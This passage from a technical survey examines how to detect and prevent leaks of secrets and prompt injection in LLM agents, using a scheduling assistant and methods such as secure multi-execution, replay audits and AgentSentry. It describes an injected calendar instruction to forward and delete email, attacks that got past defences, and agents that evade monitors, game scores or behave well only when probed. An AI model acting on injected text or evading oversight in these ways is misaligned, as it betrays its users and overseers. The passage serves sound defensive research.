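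Dongol used a proof assistant to check a simple defence. At the moment the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Every plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call, and that the secret does not affect when the model follows these instructions. Withdrawing the tools after the untrusted text arrives is too late, since the model can follow an injected instruction before they are withdrawn.

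This defence also makes agents less useful. An agent cannot answer an email it has read if the monitor has withdrawn the tool for sending mail. The definition does not account for this loss because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too, so even a monitor that blocks everything makes every agent relatively secure.

Asking the user to approve each message keeps the tool usable but can leave a smaller leak. Suppose she approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction triggers an attempt to send private data before the planned reply goes out. The monitor allows this only if the private data matches the approved text, and the message is then sent one step early. An observer who can time messages therefore learns whether the private data matches the approved text.

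The definition can also accept a serious leak. For example, a plan might let the attacker submit a guess and have the agent reply whether it equals a secret code. For any two codes, some guess tells them apart, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between every pair. An injection that makes the agent send the whole code therefore counts as relatively secure, even though each guess would have revealed only whether it was right. Dongol offers a stricter version that limits how the attacker's content for the reference agent may depend on the secret.

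The scheduling assistant violates relative security if an injected instruction makes it choose slots by the reason for an appointment. If its own plan makes it choose slots this way, it still passes, because the reference agent leaks the same information.

### Composing each message from the permitted view

The trackers have to follow secrets through a program that has already read them. Devriese and Piessens proposed a different approach in 2010, which they called secure multi-execution. It works as follows for a program with one secret and one public level:

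1. Run two copies of the program.
2. Give the public copy the real public inputs, with a dummy value in place of each secret. Give the secret copy all the real inputs.
3. Deliver public outputs only from the public copy, and secret outputs only from the secret copy.

The copy that produces the public outputs never receives the secret, so those outputs cannot depend on it. This prevents leaks through the program's choices as well as through copied data, without tracking labels inside the program. A program that already satisfies noninterference is unaffected, since replacing the secret with a dummy value does not change its public outputs. Pandey and colleagues therefore describe the method as a precise way to enforce noninterference.

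Secure multi-execution runs the program again without the secret and sends that copy's output, so a leaky program continues to work but sends different messages than it otherwise would. Because the method does not judge a trace, it does not contradict the argument that a reviewer who sees only one run must either miss leaks or raise false alarms.

An agent can apply the same idea by composing each disclosure from the permitted view alone. The scheduling assistant's public copy would receive the request and the list of free and busy slots, but not the reasons why slots are busy. Its input is the same in traces A and B, so if it is deterministic, it makes the same offer in both, and if it samples its replies, each offer has the same probability in both. The secret copy can still read the whole calendar and remind the user to prepare for her interview, but it cannot influence the message to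 her colleagues.

A designer can keep the secret out of a message without duplicating the entire agent, by starting a fresh conversation with a model, giving it only the permitted view, and having it write the message. LLMbda has operations that set the current conversation aside, start an empty one, and return to the original afterwards. The public side must also decide whether and when to send the message, because if the secret copy decided, a delay or a missing reply could reveal the secret. A user can also put the secret in the public input, for example by typing "find a time, but keep my interview quiet".

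The extra computation grows with the number of different sets of permissions among the recipients. A group of recipients with the same permissions needs one extra run, but if five recipients may each know different things, the agent may have to compose five messages separately. Tools that change something need special care, because if two copies of the agent both book a room, it is booked twice. The copies can also disagree. For example, the secret copy might tell the user it offered slot 10 when the public copy offered slot 11. The designer can prevent this by showing the secret copy each message the public copy sends, which is safe because the information flows from public to secret.

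The method also rules out helpful uses of the secret. A considerate assistant might avoid offering the hour right after an interview, but the public copy has no information about the interview. To get this behavior, the user has to add a hint to the permitted view, such as "prefer not to meet at 11", and her colleagues may then draw conclusions from the offers.

Secure multi-execution guarantees that a message reveals nothing beyond the permitted view, but the view itself can reveal too much. Colleagues who see the user's free and busy slots may notice that she is busy for the same hour every Thursday and guess that she has a standing medical appointment, even though no copy of the assistant that writes to them has read the reason.

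## Comparing runs to find violations

Running a second copy of a program can reveal a leak as well as prevent one. To find a leak, an auditor gives each copy a different secret and checks whether their public outputs match.

### Two copies as one program

Most tools for checking programs look for a bad event in a single run, so they cannot check a 2-safety requirement directly. Self-composition gets around this by joining two copies of a program into one larger program, so that each run of the larger program contains a run of each copy. Xu credits the method to Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) and to Terauchi and Aiken (2005). For the scheduling assistant, the composed program does the following:

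1. Take one request and two calendars, c and c′, with the same free and busy slots, so that D(c) = D(c′).
2. Run the first copy on the request and c. Call its message m.
3. Run the second copy on the request and c′. Call its message m′.
4. Raise an alarm if α(m) ≠ α(m′).

If the assistant is deterministic and always finishes, it obeys the rule about purpose exactly when the composed program can never raise the alarm. Never raising the alarm is an ordinary safety property, because a single run that raises it proves the violation. If c contains an ordinary meeting and c′ an interview, the composed program produces trace A, then trace B, and raises the alarm because slot 10 differs from slot 11.

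This is consistent with the proof that no trace property expresses noninterference. The alarm is a property of the composed program's traces, each of which contains two of the assistant's traces.

Checking a k-safety requirement takes k copies of the program. Adding copies does not help with generalized noninterference, which is violated when a required run is missing. The method can also overlook a leak through termination, because if one copy runs forever, the composed program never reaches the comparison.

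A solver can search for inputs that trigger the alarm. AL-SYNTH, Pandey and colleagues' program for generating violating runs, uses a solver to find two runs with the same request, the same D and different values of α, and any such pair is a witness. The researchers checked the solver against exhaustive search on small models, and the two methods agreed for all 72 combinations of monitor and violation type. As they acknowledge, this shows that they encoded the models correctly, but not that the models resemble a real assistant.

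Searching two copies is harder because the search has to consider pairs of states, and a model with 1,000 states has a million pairs. A language model is far too large to search this way, but an auditor can still run the composed program on inputs she chooses, which amounts to making paired runs.

### Monitors that remember earlier runs

A monitor can also compare runs from ordinary use. For a HyperLTL formula that begins with two "for all" quantifiers, the simplest monitor stores every run and compares each new run with all the stored ones.

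Some requirements can be checked without comparing every pair of runs. To check the scheduling rule, the monitor only needs a table that lists, for each combination of request and D(calendar), the value of α(message) that the assistant produced. When a combination comes up again, the monitor checks that the new value matches the earlier one. A thousand runs then take at most 999 comparisons instead of 499,500.

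But few runs will match, because a week with 40 one-hour slots has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible patterns of free and busy slots. The assistant could leak for years before the same pattern and request occurred together twice.

Even with plenty of matching runs, the quantifiers limit what a finite set of logs can prove.

| Requirement | Can logs prove a violation? | Can logs prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
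| Any two runs with the same public input have the same public output | Yes | No |
| Some two runs with the same request offer different slots | No | Yes |
| For any two runs, there is a third that combines the secret of one with the public events of the other | No | No |

The next run might break observational determinism, the requirement in the top row, so logs cannot confirm it unless the system is deterministic and the logs already cover every possible input. The requirement in the middle row needs only one suitable pair, which may always turn up later. Logs also cannot prove compliance with generalized noninterference, in the bottom row, because a new run may require further runs that the system cannot produce.

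### Replaying a request with one input changed

An auditor can create matching runs by replaying a request with one input changed, instead of waiting for them to occur. Xu extended the two-run test for leakage between customers to as many as eight replays and used seven language models to compare the values the assistant had stated.

This comparison misses a leak only if the other customer has the same value in every replay. With four equally likely values, the probability of this is 1/4 for two replays and (1/4)^(k−1) for k replays.

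| Replays | Expected accuracy of a perfect comparison | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 99.8% |

A few replays are enough here because this leak replaces the stated value outright. Detecting a slight tendency takes far more. Suppose an auditor wants to detect whether a hidden fact shifts the scheduling assistant's probability of offering a morning slot by ε.

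1. She replays the request k times with the fact true and k times with it false, and notes the share of morning offers in each group.
2. Each share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√k. The difference between the shares has a standard deviation of about 0.7/√k.
3. She reports a leak if the shares differ by more than ε/2, which is halfway between no difference and the difference she is looking for.
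4. To keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss at 5 percent each, ε/2 must be about 1.64 standard deviations. This gives k ≈ 5.4/ε².

| Chance of a morning offer if the fact is true or false | Replays needed for each value of the fact |
|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | About 135 |
| 51% or 49% | About 13,500 |
| 50.1% or 49.9% | About 1.4 million |

These figures apply when she knows which offer the fact would make more likely. Xu proves that no test can avoid the growth with 1/ε².

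Establishing a leak can therefore take more runs than exploiting it. An outsider who already knows that the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent needs about 65 replies to guess the fact with 95 percent accuracy, while the auditor needs about 270 replays to show that the fact has any effect.

The auditor's task is harder still if she compares whole replies instead of two kinds of offer. Two honest replies to the same request will usually differ in wording, so she has to compare two unknown distributions over many possible texts. According to a known result that Xu cites, the number of replays she needs then grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of replies she distinguishes.

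### Which parts of a reply to compare

One remedy is to compare only the part of the reply that matters, but this misses leaks in the other parts. Xu tested this with replies that answered the request and also mentioned an extra attribute. Either the answer or the extra attribute could come from the other customer's data.

| What the models compared | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught in the passing remark | Clean replies flagged |
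|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

GPT-4o was the only model tested that fell between these extremes. It did not literally follow the instruction to compare everything. It flagged 6 percent of clean replies but caught only 40 percent of the leaks in the passing remark.

A simple model explains the conflict. Let p be the probability that a leak falls in the parts the auditor compares, and let β be the probability that none of those parts differs between two runs for a harmless reason.

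1. She passes a clean pair with probability β.
2. She misses a leak only if it falls outside the parts she compares and none of those parts changes harmlessly. This has probability (1 − p)β, so she catches a leak with probability 1 − (1 − p)β.
3. Her balanced accuracy is therefore 1/2 + pβ/2.

Comparing one more part raises p but lowers β. Suppose a reply has 20 parts that are equally likely to carry a leak, and each changes harmlessly in 10 percent of pairs. Comparing one part gives an accuracy of about 52 percent, and comparing all 20 gives 56 percent. The best choice is to compare nine or ten parts, which gives only 59 percent. If each part changes harmlessly in 1 percent of pairs instead, comparing all 20 gives 91 percent.

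Reducing harmless variation therefore helps more than choosing the right parts. An auditor can do this by comparing the slots offered in messages instead of their wording. The function α in the scheduling rule serves the same purpose.

The models in the replay test sometimes made this adjustment without being asked. Xu told them to block any reply that differed in any way between replays, which should have made them block nearly everything and score 50 percent. They averaged between 79 and 92 percent, because six of the seven compared only the stated value. Qwen-2.5-72B followed the rule literally and scored about 55 percent, so an operator can hardly rely on a reviewer model to correct a bad rule.

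A model that does well on one requirement can also do poorly on another. For sycophancy, Xu replayed each question with the opposite opinion and gave the models both runs and a comparison rule. The models averaged 83.9 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for leakage between customers, but individual scores ranged from 50 to 100 percent. GPT-4o mini scored in the high nineties on leakage and 50 percent on sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 99 percent without the rule and 89 percent with it.

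When the runs grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven models lost up to 39 percentage points, while the others held steady or improved. Where the answer is a single field, such as a true-or-false verdict, ordinary code can make the comparison and avoid these failures.

### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6

Pandey and colleagues tested whether a commercial model breaks the scheduling rule by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent under two conditions. Both conditions had the same free and busy slots, but the hidden reason for a busy slot differed. They fixed the experimental plan in advance and interleaved the two conditions. They also required the agent to share availability in most runs, since an agent that always refuses would seem perfectly secure.

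The 80 runs contained no violation. An agent that broke the rule in 3.7 percent of runs would complete 80 runs without a violation 5 percent of the time, so the upper bound on the violation rate is 3.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. An agent that broke the rule in 1 percent of runs would complete 80 runs without a violation about 45 percent of the time. The bound applies only to this task and these prompts.

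Their first analysis had found a statistically significant leak, which persisted when they repeated the analysis with different random seeds. But when they read the messages, they saw that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their program had counted occurrences of a word, and the phrasing around that word happened to differ. They removed the result because α ignores phrasing.

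That was the right decision under their policy, but the phrasing might still have been harmful. If the phrasing did depend on the hidden reason, someone with enough messages might learn to infer the reason from it, much as Fairoze and colleagues' decoders recovered secrets from the length of replies. Repeating the comparison with new messages and new reasons could show whether the difference was a coincidence.

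### Replays while the agent works

An operator can also use replays to stop an action before it takes effect. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against injected instructions that pauses each time a tool returns a result, after the agent has proposed its next action but before it carries it out. The defence then restores the saved state and has the model generate its next action under four conditions.

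| What the model is asked | Tool result as received | Tool result without the suspected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Does it propose the pending action? | Does it still propose the pending action? |
| Whether the tool result tries to control the agent | What action does the tool result call for? | Does that action disappear? |

The answers in the bottom row identify the suspected instructions and what they would make the agent do. The top row tests whether the pending action depends on them. If the action disappears when the instructions are removed and the user's request is unchanged, the defence withholds the action and lets the agent continue from the cleaned tool result. It also checks for influence that grows over several steps and for actions that an earlier tool result called for.

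In one test, a user asked for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry told the agent to read her unread email, forward it to a stranger and delete the evidence. The agent first looked up a contact and then created the appointment. It still proposed both actions when the injected text was removed. It then proposed reading the unread email, but did not do so when the injected text was removed, so the defence blocked the action. The agent completed the appointment without accessing the email.

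Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. None of 949 attacks succeeded against any of the three models. Without a defence, average success rates ranged from 26 to 39 percent. The agents completed 76 percent of users' tasks under attack, compared with about half without the defence. In harmless runs, the defence intervened in 2 to 5 percent of tasks and roughly doubled the time they took.

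Much of the defence's usefulness comes from letting the agent continue from the cleaned result. On AgentDojo's office tasks, a version that stopped the agent at every alarm also blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 55 percent of tasks, compared with 92 percent under the full defence.

The choice of what to change in a replay also matters. AttriGuard, an earlier defence that also replays agents with altered tool results, intervened in 21 to 26 percent of the same harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that altering a tool result can change actions that legitimately depend on it. For example, an agent that pays a bill should pay a different amount if the bill changes.

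Longer and more specialised attacks did better against AgentSentry. When attackers delayed the harmful action, hid it in the agent's memory or spread it over several documents, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Two of 19 working attacks designed to evade the defence succeeded. Both presented the attacker's address as an ordinary fact, such as a recipient's contact details, so the defence had no instruction to remove.

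The defence ran each condition once, with the models at their most predictable setting. For an agent that samples its actions, it would need to replay each condition several times. It also would not find the scheduling assistant's leak, because the defence never changes the reason for a busy slot.

### Estimating rates and worst cases

To compare defences, researchers usually need to know how often an attack changes an agent's behaviour. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay estimate this by subtracting the rate of forbidden events in harmless control runs from the rate in paired runs with an attack. If an agent reveals a marked secret in 30 percent of attacks and a forbidden marker appears in 5 percent of controls, the attack's estimated effect is 25 percentage points.

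They also record whether a defence removed the forbidden text before the model read its input. Let q be the share of attacks in which the text remains visible. The overall rate of violations is

q · (rate when the text is visible) + (1 − q) · (rate when it is not)

Two defences can have the same low rate for different reasons. One might warn the model to ignore the text, which leaves q at 1 and makes safety depend entirely on how the model responds. Another might remove the text, so that the model can produce the marker only by inventing it or getting it from elsewhere. The difference matters when choosing a defence because a new model or a cleverly worded attack could make the warning useless.

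An average over attacks says little about the worst case. Ahmadian and Torfah developed a logic for requirements that combine averages with maximums and minimums. Their example asks for the highest probability with which an attacker can guess a user's password in one try:

MAX π₁. E π₂. success(π₁, π₂)

Here π₁ supplies the guess and π₂ supplies the password. For a fixed guess, E averages over users to give the chance that the guess is right. MAX picks the best guess.

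For the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of samples N:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With this many samples, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Keeping the error within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence takes 185 samples, and keeping it within 0.01 takes about 18,400. A maximum is harder to estimate because the worst case may be missing from the sample. Ahmadian and Torfah extrapolate from the highest observed values, which works only if the underlying distribution is well behaved.

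Combining the two multiplies the number of samples needed, because the tool has to estimate a new average for every guess it tries. With an allowed error of 0.02, the password example took between 17 and 37 million samples, depending on how many passwords were possible. The estimates came within 0.003 of the true values. Simulating a log-in takes little compute, and the tool finished in two to six minutes. At one cent per run, 17 million runs of an AI agent would cost about $170,000.

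Statistical methods can also miss rare violations. Ahmadian and Torfah compared their tool with an exact model checker, and in some cases only the model checker found a violation. This is consistent with their guarantee, which does not cover events with a probability below ε. An agent that sells a customer's data once in 10,000 conversations could pass such a test.

### Reading many logs without rerunning anything

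Some evidence comes from comparing runs that nobody planned as pairs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Xu, Stein and colleagues, 2026) pools evidence from sets of 10 to 600 traces to look for abuse that someone has spread over many runs and for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored.

Their method observes what happened, while a replay changes an input. The difference matters when several things vary together. Suppose that, in its logs, the scheduling assistant offers late slots more often in weeks with interviews. The interviews might be the reason, or they might fall in busy weeks when only late slots are free. An analyst can compare weeks with similar free and busy slots, but she can control only for differences that she knows about and that the logs record. A replay that changes only the reason for a busy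 slot rules out the other explanations.

One advantage of observation is that logs contain requests from real users, including situations an auditor would never have thought to create. An analyst can also search logs for connections between users, which matters when several accounts share a harmful task. Replaying one account's run with an altered input would not reveal the other accounts.

More logs are not always enough, though. Xu reports a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) of attacks that an AI agent spreads over several changes to a shared code base. Monitors that merely received more of the history remained easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes lowered the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93 to 47 percent.

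### What can go wrong with a replay

A replay can do real damage if it repeats the agent's actions. For example, a replay that tests whether untrusted text influenced a payment could pay the supplier a second time. AgentSentry avoids this by reusing recorded tool results and never carrying out the actions that the model proposes in a replay.

Recorded results work only while the replay follows the original run. If the changed input leads the agent to search for something else, there is no recorded result to return. AgentSentry avoids this problem because it compares only the next action, but such a comparison can miss differences that appear later. To follow the replay further, an auditor needs a separate copy of the environment, with its own calendar, mailbox and bank account. The copy has to be realistic enough that the agent acts as it would in the original.

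The environment may also change between runs. If a colleague books slot 10 after the original run, the assistant will offer a different slot in the replay, whatever the hidden reason is. The provider might also update the model. Restoring a saved state prevents some of these differences, and alternating between conditions, as Pandey and colleagues did, stops gradual changes from affecting one condition more than the other. An auditor can also replay the request unchanged to measure how much the replies normally vary.

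Choosing what to change takes judgement. To turn an interview into an ordinary meeting, the auditor may have to change the invitation, the reminder and the recruiter's email as well as the calendar. If she changes only the calendar, the agent may react to the contradiction between the records. If she changes too much, she may alter information that the agent is allowed to use, such as the length of the appointment. A replay can also test only for influences that somebody thought to vary, which is why the two attacks that presented false facts got past AgentSentry.

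An attacker may also try to confuse the comparison. Xu cites research in which irrelevant features changed language models' preferences in about 35 percent of cases when the models compared two answers, and in 9 percent when they scored each answer separately. Checking whether two values are equal should be less vulnerable than choosing the better of two answers. But someone who controls the other customer's data might plant distracting text in it, and Xu thinks the most important open question about the method is whether this would work.

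Finally, the agent may behave differently because it is in a replay. Xu points out that a system able to recognise a probe can behave well during it, so matching replays show only what the system did in those runs. An assistant that leaks in normal use could offer slot 10 in every replay, whatever the calendar contains.

An auditor can look for this by replaying real requests unchanged and comparing the new replies with the originals. Suppose the assistant offered a colleague slot 11 in the week of the interview but consistently offers slot 10 when the auditor replays that week. Then either the environment has changed or the replay has changed the agent's behaviour. This comparison can expose the leak only if the logs include weeks in which the assistant leaked, and the auditor needs enough of those weeks to rule out chance.
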